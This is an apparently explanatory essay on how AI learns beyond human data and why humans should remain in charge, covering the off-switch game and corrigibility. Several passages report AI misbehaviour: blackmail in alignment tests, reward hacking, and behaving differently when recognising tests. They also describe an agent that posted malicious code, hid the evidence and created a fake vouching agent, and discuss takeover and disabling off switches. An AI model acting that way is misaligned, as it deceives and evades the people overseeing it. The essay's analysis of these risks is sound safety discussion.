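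When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, the rate of blackmail also fell, from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Some showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation, and the narrator described what the character was thinking, so the stories included some of the reasoning that ordinary text leaves out. The improvement persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning.

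The experiments cannot quite show that the models learned the reasons for good behaviour. The explanations in the training data were ones that Claude gave to users with its private reasoning switched off, and a model can learn from text to produce good explanations without going through the reasoning they describe. Better behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more useful evidence, and training on reasons did have an advantage there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

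Scores near zero should also be read with care, because Sonnet 4.5 often recognised such tests as tests, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to partly suppress this recognition, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Højmark and colleagues found the problem growing in that kind of training.

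Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over better than other training, but even the better training may not carry over well enough. Lindsey also reports more recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, even though Anthropic had applied the improved methods to every model since Opus 4.5.

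Models may also come to need less human help to devise this kind of training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a fault to correct in another model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip, and kept trying to improve the scores. Across ten such faults, the best of these methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas did not improve the automated researchers' results.

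This is evidence that AI no longer needs human ideas, at least in this kind of work. But Claude had learned from human text, people had written most of the literature it searched, and people had decided what would count as deception and how to measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults for which public tests already existed, so that they could use a benchmark to check whether a method worked. For faults that nobody knows how to measure, a person still has to judge the result and may be wrong.

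## What AI learns without human examples

If human records limited what AI could do, a system trained on them could repeat and recombine what people know but never go beyond it. One way to test this is to look at systems that improve without human examples. A few game-playing programs have learned without any. Many language models start from human text and then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

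### Self-play

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict strong human players' moves from records of their games, and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without those records. It started with random moves, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied much the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

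AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network to choose which continuations to explore. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ends, training brings the network's guesses closer to the moves the search rated highly, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better. Because the program plays both sides, its opponent is always about as strong as it is.

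People gave AlphaZero the rules, the goal of winning, the learning algorithm and the computers, but no games, openings or advice about good positions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. In these games, a program could learn without human examples and go beyond what people knew. But a computer can play millions of games of Go and determine the winner every time, and nobody can simulate a hospital that well. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world.

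### Learning from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies part of this method to language models. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the term to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. For example, a model might have to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 2. It writes eight solutions, each with reasoning and a final answer. A checker compares each answer with the stored one, 71, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight answers match, the average reward is 0.25.

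GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, then compares each attempt with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are and is 0.433 for this group. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the words of the two passing attempts more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Then the model moves on to other problems.

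Unusual results have the most influence. If seven of the eight attempts had passed, each pass would get only +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The checker grades only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck gets +1.73 for every word, including its mistakes. Over many problems, sound reasoning should pass more often than luck, so training should strengthen it more.

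People don't have to write solutions for the model to copy. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that this lets the model explore different lines of reasoning, whereas training on demonstrations ties it to one. People still write most of the problems, and someone has to build the checker.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A computer can compare two numbers, run a program against a set of tests, or verify each line of a formal proof, and it can do so millions of times. It can't grade a eulogy this way, or evaluate a medical treatment whose effects take ten years to appear. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* suggests that problems without a clear right answer may be the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning.

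Developers can use another model to do the grading, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* warns that both learned and hand-designed rewards are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Even a software test is vulnerable if it checks only five inputs, because a program can pass by storing the five expected outputs.

### The case for an era of experience

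Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from the consequences of its actions in many more areas of life than games and mathematics. They describe an era of simulation, in which programs mastered games, followed by an era of human data, which produced language models. In their view, AI became much broader with the shift to human data but lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect an era of experience to combine the two strengths.

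Silver and Sutton argue that the best human text is running out, and that it can't contain theorems nobody has discovered. Human judgement is another limit, because a system trained on experts' ratings of untested research plans cannot learn to propose good plans that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. People can still provide these. Someone who reports that a cake tasted good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who grades the recipe without baking it does not.

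People would also choose the goals. A user might ask an assistant to improve their fitness, and a neural network would turn their heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward. If the user was unhappy with the results, their feedback would change how the network combined these measurements. This way, a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that practice can far exceed the examples a system started with. It doesn't show that a general system can do without human examples, and The Decoder notes that AlphaProof also used a pretrained language model.

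Learning outside mathematics would be slower, because a drug trial takes years however fast the computers are. The measurements would also be less reliable than a proof checker. Some heart medicines lower the resting heart rate, so an assistant could improve that number without making anyone fitter.

Silver left DeepMind to pursue this approach at a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune (2026) described the method as learning from experience rather than historical data, and Silver as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who had argued that no other method could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed round, and that its goal is superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his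 superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power.

Three of the researchers Silver hired had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned from recordings of human matches before it practised against copies of itself, so even a well-defined game can be hard to learn from scratch. Ineffable has the money and staff for a serious attempt, but that is not evidence that a general system can learn without human examples.

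### Success within k attempts

A language model that has practised against a checker usually solves more problems, but it may have been able to solve them already. Researchers investigate this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

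Before reinforcement learning, a model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 30 percent of the time and the other 2 percent of the time. Afterwards, it might solve the easier problem 90 percent of the time and the harder one never. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate would rise from 16 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly solve the easier problem and have a 92 percent chance of solving the harder one, for an average of 96 percent. The trained model would average 50 percent.

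Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems on one mathematics benchmark before training than after it. The original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself.

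Later studies found similar patterns. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, by 2.1 percentage points when it had one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7 to 63.3 percent when it had 64. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual recall and found that the trained models' advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. It concludes that training mainly helps models retrieve facts they already hold. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of solutions a model already has.

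One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that standard training helped at every value of $k$. But Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing by reading the solutions to 25 hard problems that the original model had occasionally solved. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the effect in mathematics but not all of it.

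A more basic difficulty with pass@k is that any model can pass any problem if it gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random words would eventually spell out a correct solution. Saying that a model "already contains" an answer is therefore informative only if the model finds it within a realistic number of attempts, such as the 128 to 1,024 that they consider.

### When training adds an ability

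In some experiments, reinforcement learning seems to do more than increase how often a model gives answers it could already produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one operation to the result of another, and it could then chain more operations than it had practised. Ordinary next-word training on the same data did not have this effect.

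*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less optimistic result on chains of algebra problems. When the model had seen examples with two parts, reinforcement learning helped it solve chains of three to five parts. Without any such examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately.

The two results fit together if the model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes a model's ability to carry out the separate steps of a solution from its chance of producing a complete one. Reinforcement learning can make complete solutions common if the model already produces them occasionally, but if it knows the steps and never puts them together, every attempt fails and the checker has nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments, models that never combined the steps failed to improve even when they performed each one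 reliably, but a modest number of worked examples combining the steps made large gains possible.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems that most need new reasoning are those just beyond a model's reach, and that these provide no training signal without extra structure. More worked examples can help, but so can rewarding partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced the desired solution about 0.5 percent of the time. Rewarding only complete solutions failed, but rewarding progress along the way raised the rate to nearly 50 percent.

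In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could follow the change in detail because they used an artificial language and controlled everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning first made the model better at single steps. Then the model began to combine several steps into valid shortcuts and reuse them. They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, simplified logic circuits. After training, it could find compact solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. The evidence in *KARL* (2026) is weaker. Its trained search agent did better in two attempts than the original did in 16, but Yue and colleagues saw many of their crossovers only after more than 16 attempts.

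Agents may gain more because their tasks take many steps. A model with a 90 percent chance of making each of 50 necessary moves would complete all of them only about 0.5 percent of the time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew, even though their individual moves were no better on average. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, the trained agent chose the better move in only 42.8 percent of situations, but it did so 65.7 percent of the time just after a mistake. It finished 51.3 percent of the games in which it had made such a mistake, compared with 38.6 percent for the original. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when it had few moves left to recover.

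The findings of Yue and colleagues probably hold for the kind of training they studied, where the model gives a single answer and gets a reward only at the end. They suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might do more. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. In a long chain of familiar steps, the only new thing may be how the steps are combined, but this is also true of many human proofs.

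### Mathematics beyond the human record

Mathematics is a good place to look for results that were not in the training data, because a proof checker can confirm them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs separating major complexity classes, and solutions to many combinatorial conjectures. A 16-year-old produced some of these solutions by running her own AI pipeline on a laptop.

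Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

When $s$ is 2, for example, the total is about 1.64. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem, is that all the other points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

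The theorem limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below $x$ is off by at most $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x / (8\pi)$ for $x$ of at least 2,657. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the proof guarantees that the formula comes within about 1.1 million of that number. The guarantee also holds for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

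Computers had checked trillions of the points, so the human record held a great deal of evidence for the hypothesis, but no proof. No system could have produced one by repeating what people had written. Someone could still credit the advance to the people involved, because VentureBeat reports that human researchers set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. This is a fair objection to calling such work autonomous, but it is much weaker support for the idea of a ceiling, since people had been supplying strategies for 167 years without getting a proof.

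Another objection is that AI only combines published ideas. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report about an article in *Nature*, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT considers the result real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of trying every possibility. But the system also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he does not think it made a leap like Einstein's.

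### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test for that kind of leap. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity and his 1911 paper on how gravity bends light, but it would still have to find a new theory of space, time and gravity.

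Researchers have since tried smaller versions. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* gives its size as 3.3 billion weights and its training data as about 22 billion tokens. According to Zhang, Hla described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics without much sign of understanding it.

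Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. That thought experiment was an important step towards general relativity, and Einstein had to come up with it himself. Anyone who runs such a test knows the answer and can give part of it away by choosing which puzzle to present.

Later knowledge can also get into the training data. Zhang reports that a model Nick Levine and colleagues built with a 1930 cutoff sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents may have the wrong date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that modern AI tools for converting scanned pages into text can also insert present-day facts, so the builders of Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930, used older software. Telling a current model to forget everything after a certain year does not work reliably.

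*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to look for such leaks. The researchers measured how well their model, TypewriterLM, and others like it predicted text about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Predictions became worse around each model's cutoff date, as they should. But this cannot rule out leaks, because a model's training text could omit most later events and still include one modern physics book.

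The failures so far are only weak evidence of a limit, because these models are very small. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the public text that Epoch AI estimates is available today. A current model trained on so little text would probably not prove famous theorems either. Success would be stronger evidence than failure, if the researchers could rule out leaks.

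In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that bigger models of the same kind would fail too. He distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which finds rules in many examples. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce the premises of a new theory. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it could not have come up with the assumptions themselves. He proposes giving AI a simulated physical world in which to develop such ideas.

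An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues gives this some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system. This shows that a model can make good predictions without finding a good theory. But the model was a specialised one, not a language model, so the experiment cannot establish that no language model could find one.

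### Four readings of the foundation claim

Today's language models began from human records, but AlphaZero did not. Ineffable Intelligence may find out whether a general system can also begin without human examples.

Human records do not limit what AI can learn, at least in mathematics. A model trained on human text can help prove results that no person had proved, and it can keep improving by practicing on problems with automatic checks. Human records may still be a limit for new scientific theories, where the models trained on old texts have achieved little so far and a computer cannot check the answer without experiments. For example, VentureBeat's list of November's results also includes a candidate framework for quantum gravity, and a proof checker cannot determine whether it describes nature correctly.

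Developers need few new human solutions for tasks where a checker can mark the model's answers. Some models need examples before they can succeed often enough to learn, but another model can supply them. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a weaker model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. People are harder to replace in choosing the problems, deciding what a checker should reward, and judging work that no checker can mark. This role is much smaller than writing the training data, but mistakes in it can affect everything the model learns.

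The idea that AI thinks as people do has the least support. Centaur predicted people's choices successfully, but this did not show that it reached them in the same way. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, and they doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. A checker that tests only the final answer rewards any reasoning that gets the answer right, including reasoning that people would find strange or hard to follow. The more a model learns from such checks, the less people can infer about how it reasons from its origin in human writing.

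## The argument that humans must remain in charge

Learning from human writing does not guarantee that an AI system will stay under human direction, so people who believe that humans must remain in charge usually give other reasons, often several at once. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, wrote that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". The danger is a safety concern, while the lack of fulfilment concerns agency, people's ability to run their own lives. Many people also think that only humans can legitimately make certain decisions. These arguments are separate, so a discovery that refuted one might not affect the others.

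### Safety

The safety argument starts from doubt about what AI systems are pursuing.

1. Developers cannot yet verify the goals of an advanced AI system.
2. A capable system with the wrong goals could do great harm, some of it irreversible.
3. People who can monitor, correct and stop the system can limit the harm.
4. No other available safeguard would limit it as well.
5. Therefore, people should keep these powers, at least until developers can verify the goals.

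There is good evidence that developers cannot verify goals. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. One example is the late versions of o3 that sided with their grader over OpenAI's leaders. At the same event, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human preferences, described a more alarming case. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

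Christiano thinks the harm could be permanent. He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. Even the US president would be as powerless against them as an ordinary citizen is against the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano also put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. These figures are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But much lower figures would still justify keeping humans in charge, just as a small risk of fire justifies a smoke alarm.

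The argument depends more on whether people could undo the harm. If an AI system sends out wrong invoices for a year, the company can correct them. If it has copied itself to computers that its developers can't reach, they may discover its real goals too late to do anything. Altman made a similar point about control of the future in the remark that TechRadar used for its headline, *'We can't get it back'*.

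Hinton also gave the best reason to doubt that people could limit the harm. He compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", and said there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. Even if the child had an off switch for the adult, it would be useful only if the adult didn't interfere with it.

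### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this and points out that a machine could resist even without an instinct for survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it while switched off, and staying on helps with almost any other goal too. The paper uses a simple mathematical game to find out when a machine would not disable its off switch.

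The robot moves first. It can take an action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. The human knows but cannot write it down completely.

Suppose a small company's AI system proposes to delete some old files. There is a 90 percent chance that nobody needs them. Deleting them is worth 10 points if nobody does and −20 points if somebody does. Switching the system off is worth 0. The person in charge gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not anybody needs the files.

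| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
| Ask a person who errs with probability $e$ | 0.9 × 10 × (1 − $e$) − 0.1 × 20 × $e$ | 9 − 11$e$ |

Asking a perfect person scores 2 points more than acting at once, because that person prevents the harmful deletions and allows the rest. Asking a fallible person scores 9 − 11$e$, which is more than the 7 points for acting at once only if the error rate $e$ is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Asking therefore scores 7.9 points if the person errs 10 percent of the time, but only 5.7 if they err 30 percent of the time. Most of the loss comes from blocking useful deletions, which are far more common than harmful ones.

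Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a formula for the probability that a person allows an action worth $U$:

$$P(\text{allow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

In this formula, $e$ is the constant 2.718, not the error rate. A higher $\beta$ means the person is less reliable. If $\beta$ is 5, the person blocks a useful deletion 12 percent of the time but allows a harmful one only 2 percent of the time. Asking is again worth about 7.9 points.

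Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by asking a perfectly rational human before it acts, and that it gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot's reason to ask comes entirely from the information in the human's answer, so it would have no reason to wait for a random one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

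### What happens as AI improves

Now suppose the system gets better at choosing files, and 99 percent of the deletions it proposes are useful. Acting at once is worth 9.7 points, and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1$e$. Asking is now better only if the person errs less than 2 percent of the time, and few people could do that when checking complicated work. More capable systems also tend to propose plans that are harder to evaluate, so the person's error rate is likely to rise as the permitted rate falls.

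In some cases the system would be right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. Designers could make a system defer more often by making it less certain about what people want, but it would then interrupt people constantly and be of little use. The more actions it can choose from, the more usefulness it loses.

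A more serious problem is that the system does the calculation with its own estimates. Suppose it estimates that 99.9 percent of its deletions are useful when the true figure is still 90 percent. It will not ask anyone who errs more than 0.2 percent of the time. If the person in charge errs 5 percent of the time, asking is actually worth 8.45 points and acting at once is worth 7, so the system gets a worse result by acting without asking. A system with the wrong goals is worse still, because it isn't calculating what is good for people.

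The system may also know things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this case, in which even a perfectly rational person can decide wrongly because they lack some of the facts. And if the system can learn what people want from something other than the person's decision, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out what they want, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

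### Corrigibility

Many researchers therefore want AI systems to accept correction and shutdown even when the systems calculate that resisting would be better. This property is called corrigibility. A corrigible system can refuse to help with a crime, but it does not resist when the people responsible for it try to retrain it or switch it off.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues made an early attempt to describe such a system mathematically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this work looked for an addition to a system's goals that would make it allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. One approach is to compensate the system for being switched off. If the deletion system expects 7 points from acting, its designers can give it 7 points when someone switches it off, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But it also gains nothing by protecting the switch, so if a software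 update broke the switch, the system would have no reason to tell anyone. At best, this work produced indifference to being switched off, which is weaker than cooperation.

The off-switch game gives an AI system a positive reason to cooperate, but only if the system's uncertainty is accurate. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programming error in such a system's beliefs about human goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that developers have checked, rather than on the whole system's beliefs being correct.

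When a corrigible system defers to a person who errs 30 percent of the time, it loses 1.3 points on every decision if its own estimates are right. Accepting this loss makes sense while nobody can tell a system with accurate estimates from an overconfident one, because deferring protects people from the overconfident one. This argument weakens as developers get better at checking systems, so safety justifies human control only while people can't tell which kind of system they have.

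### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument does not depend on whether AI makes mistakes.

1. Some decisions affect a person's life, freedom or other basic interests.
2. Someone subject to such a decision is entitled to have a person or institution answer for it.
3. An AI system cannot answer for a decision in the required way.
4. Therefore, people must keep authority over such decisions.

Pope Leo XIV defended a version of this argument in October 2026, in a speech to AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. Leo XIV (2026) argues in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, the Italian text of the speech, that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity", in the English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's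 development*. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

If a border system wrongly refuses a traveller, an official can explain the decision, admit a mistake and lose their job over it. An AI system can produce an explanation and even an apology, but it has no job or money to lose. Even if the AI system is wrong less often than the official, the traveller is still entitled to an answer from a person.

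The argument doesn't require a person to approve every decision. A bank can answer in court for loans that its software refuses, even if no employee looked at the applications. But the bank must be able to find out why the software refused them, change the software, and compensate the applicants. If an official approves a thousand cases a day without reading them, there is someone to blame but little real accountability, and the approvals don't meet the Pope's requirement to be "informed."

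Decisions about AI itself also need legitimacy. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. It also said that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The principle is hard to put into practice because an AI system can affect people in countries whose voters have no influence over the company that made it.

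### Agency

A third reason for human control would remain even if AI systems were safe and somebody answered for everything they did.

1. A good life includes making important choices, as well as enjoying good results.
2. If AI systems made those choices, people would lose this part of a good life even if the results were excellent.
3. Therefore, people should keep those choices, even at some cost in results.

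If parents chose their adult child's job, home and spouse, many people would think something had gone wrong, even if the parents chose well and the child was happier than most. Christiano extends the idea to humanity as a whole. According to Wells, he said that even if nobody died, an AI takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

Altman gave the same kind of reason in a post on X, reported in Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. He rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. He and Pachocki expect "deciding what is worth doing" to be an important role for people in the long term. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, presents human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people.

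However, nobody makes all their own choices. Patients follow their doctors' advice and passengers leave the flying to the pilot, and few of them feel less free for it. They chose whom to trust and can usually choose someone else next time. The agency argument is therefore much stronger against arrangements people cannot reverse than against delegation in general. It is also stronger for decisions about how to live than for technical ones. People give up very little agency by letting an AI system design a bridge, but more by letting it decide whether their town should have one.

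Voters can act together to remove a government, and they make most of the decisions about their own lives. An AI system that nobody could remove would end the first power and might end the second. Most people therefore have power to lose, although a critic might say that they already have almost no influence over the direction of society, since one vote in a national election hardly ever decides the result.

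### When machines judge better than people

In some fields, machines already make better decisions than the people who would check them. If a hospital's software recognises a disease more accurately than its doctors, letting the doctors overrule it could harm patients.

The safety argument can accommodate this because it concerns the power to correct and stop a system, not the power to make each decision. A hospital could let the software diagnose individual scans and still withdraw it if results got worse. The off-switch game also suggests that asking a fallible person is much more valuable when the machine's rare mistakes are catastrophic. The improved deletion system, with its 1 percent chance of losing 20 points, should usually act alone. If the possible loss were 2,000 points instead, acting alone would be worth −10.1 points, and asking would be better than doing nothing even if the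 person erred almost a third of the time.

Better judgement in one field is also not evidence of better goals. Hinton says that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things, and he calls this "the central difficulty". The agent with the false second identity was more dangerous because it was good at persuading people.

### Which humans?

A dictator or a single company commanding an army of obedient machines would satisfy the demand that humans remain in charge. Corrigibility could make this worse, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, while a system that accepts all retraining can have its objections removed.

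Altman has acknowledged the danger. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes him as writing that power could be held either by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or in a decentralised way by people. He and Pachocki prefer the second and promise everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". But Altman runs one of the companies that could end up with this power, so his stated preference is weak evidence that power will be shared.

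The safety argument doesn't address this objection on its own, because it requires only that somebody be able to stop the system, no matter who. The legitimacy argument does, because it also requires whoever controls the machines to be accountable to others. Leo XIV said that this accountability would take institutions with shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to challenge decisions and remedy harm.

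Spreading power over AI conflicts somewhat with keeping it safe. If a billion people each control a powerful system, no small group can dominate them, but nobody can switch off all the dangerous systems. If one organisation can switch off every system, it can respond quickly to a dangerous one, but the rest of the world has to trust that organisation. Separating the power to use AI from the power to stop it might help. For example, many people could use AI for their own purposes while an accountable public body could stop a dangerous system, much as drivers choose their own destinations but cannot decide whether their brakes are safe enough.

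### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without any machine seizing it. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them, and citizens might lose much of their influence even if they keep the right to vote.

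Competition would drive this process. Suppose an insurance company has a person approve each decision its AI system makes. A rival removes this step, answers customers within seconds and charges less, so the first company has to do the same or lose its customers, though neither meant to give up human control. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who describes organisations similarly giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal was.

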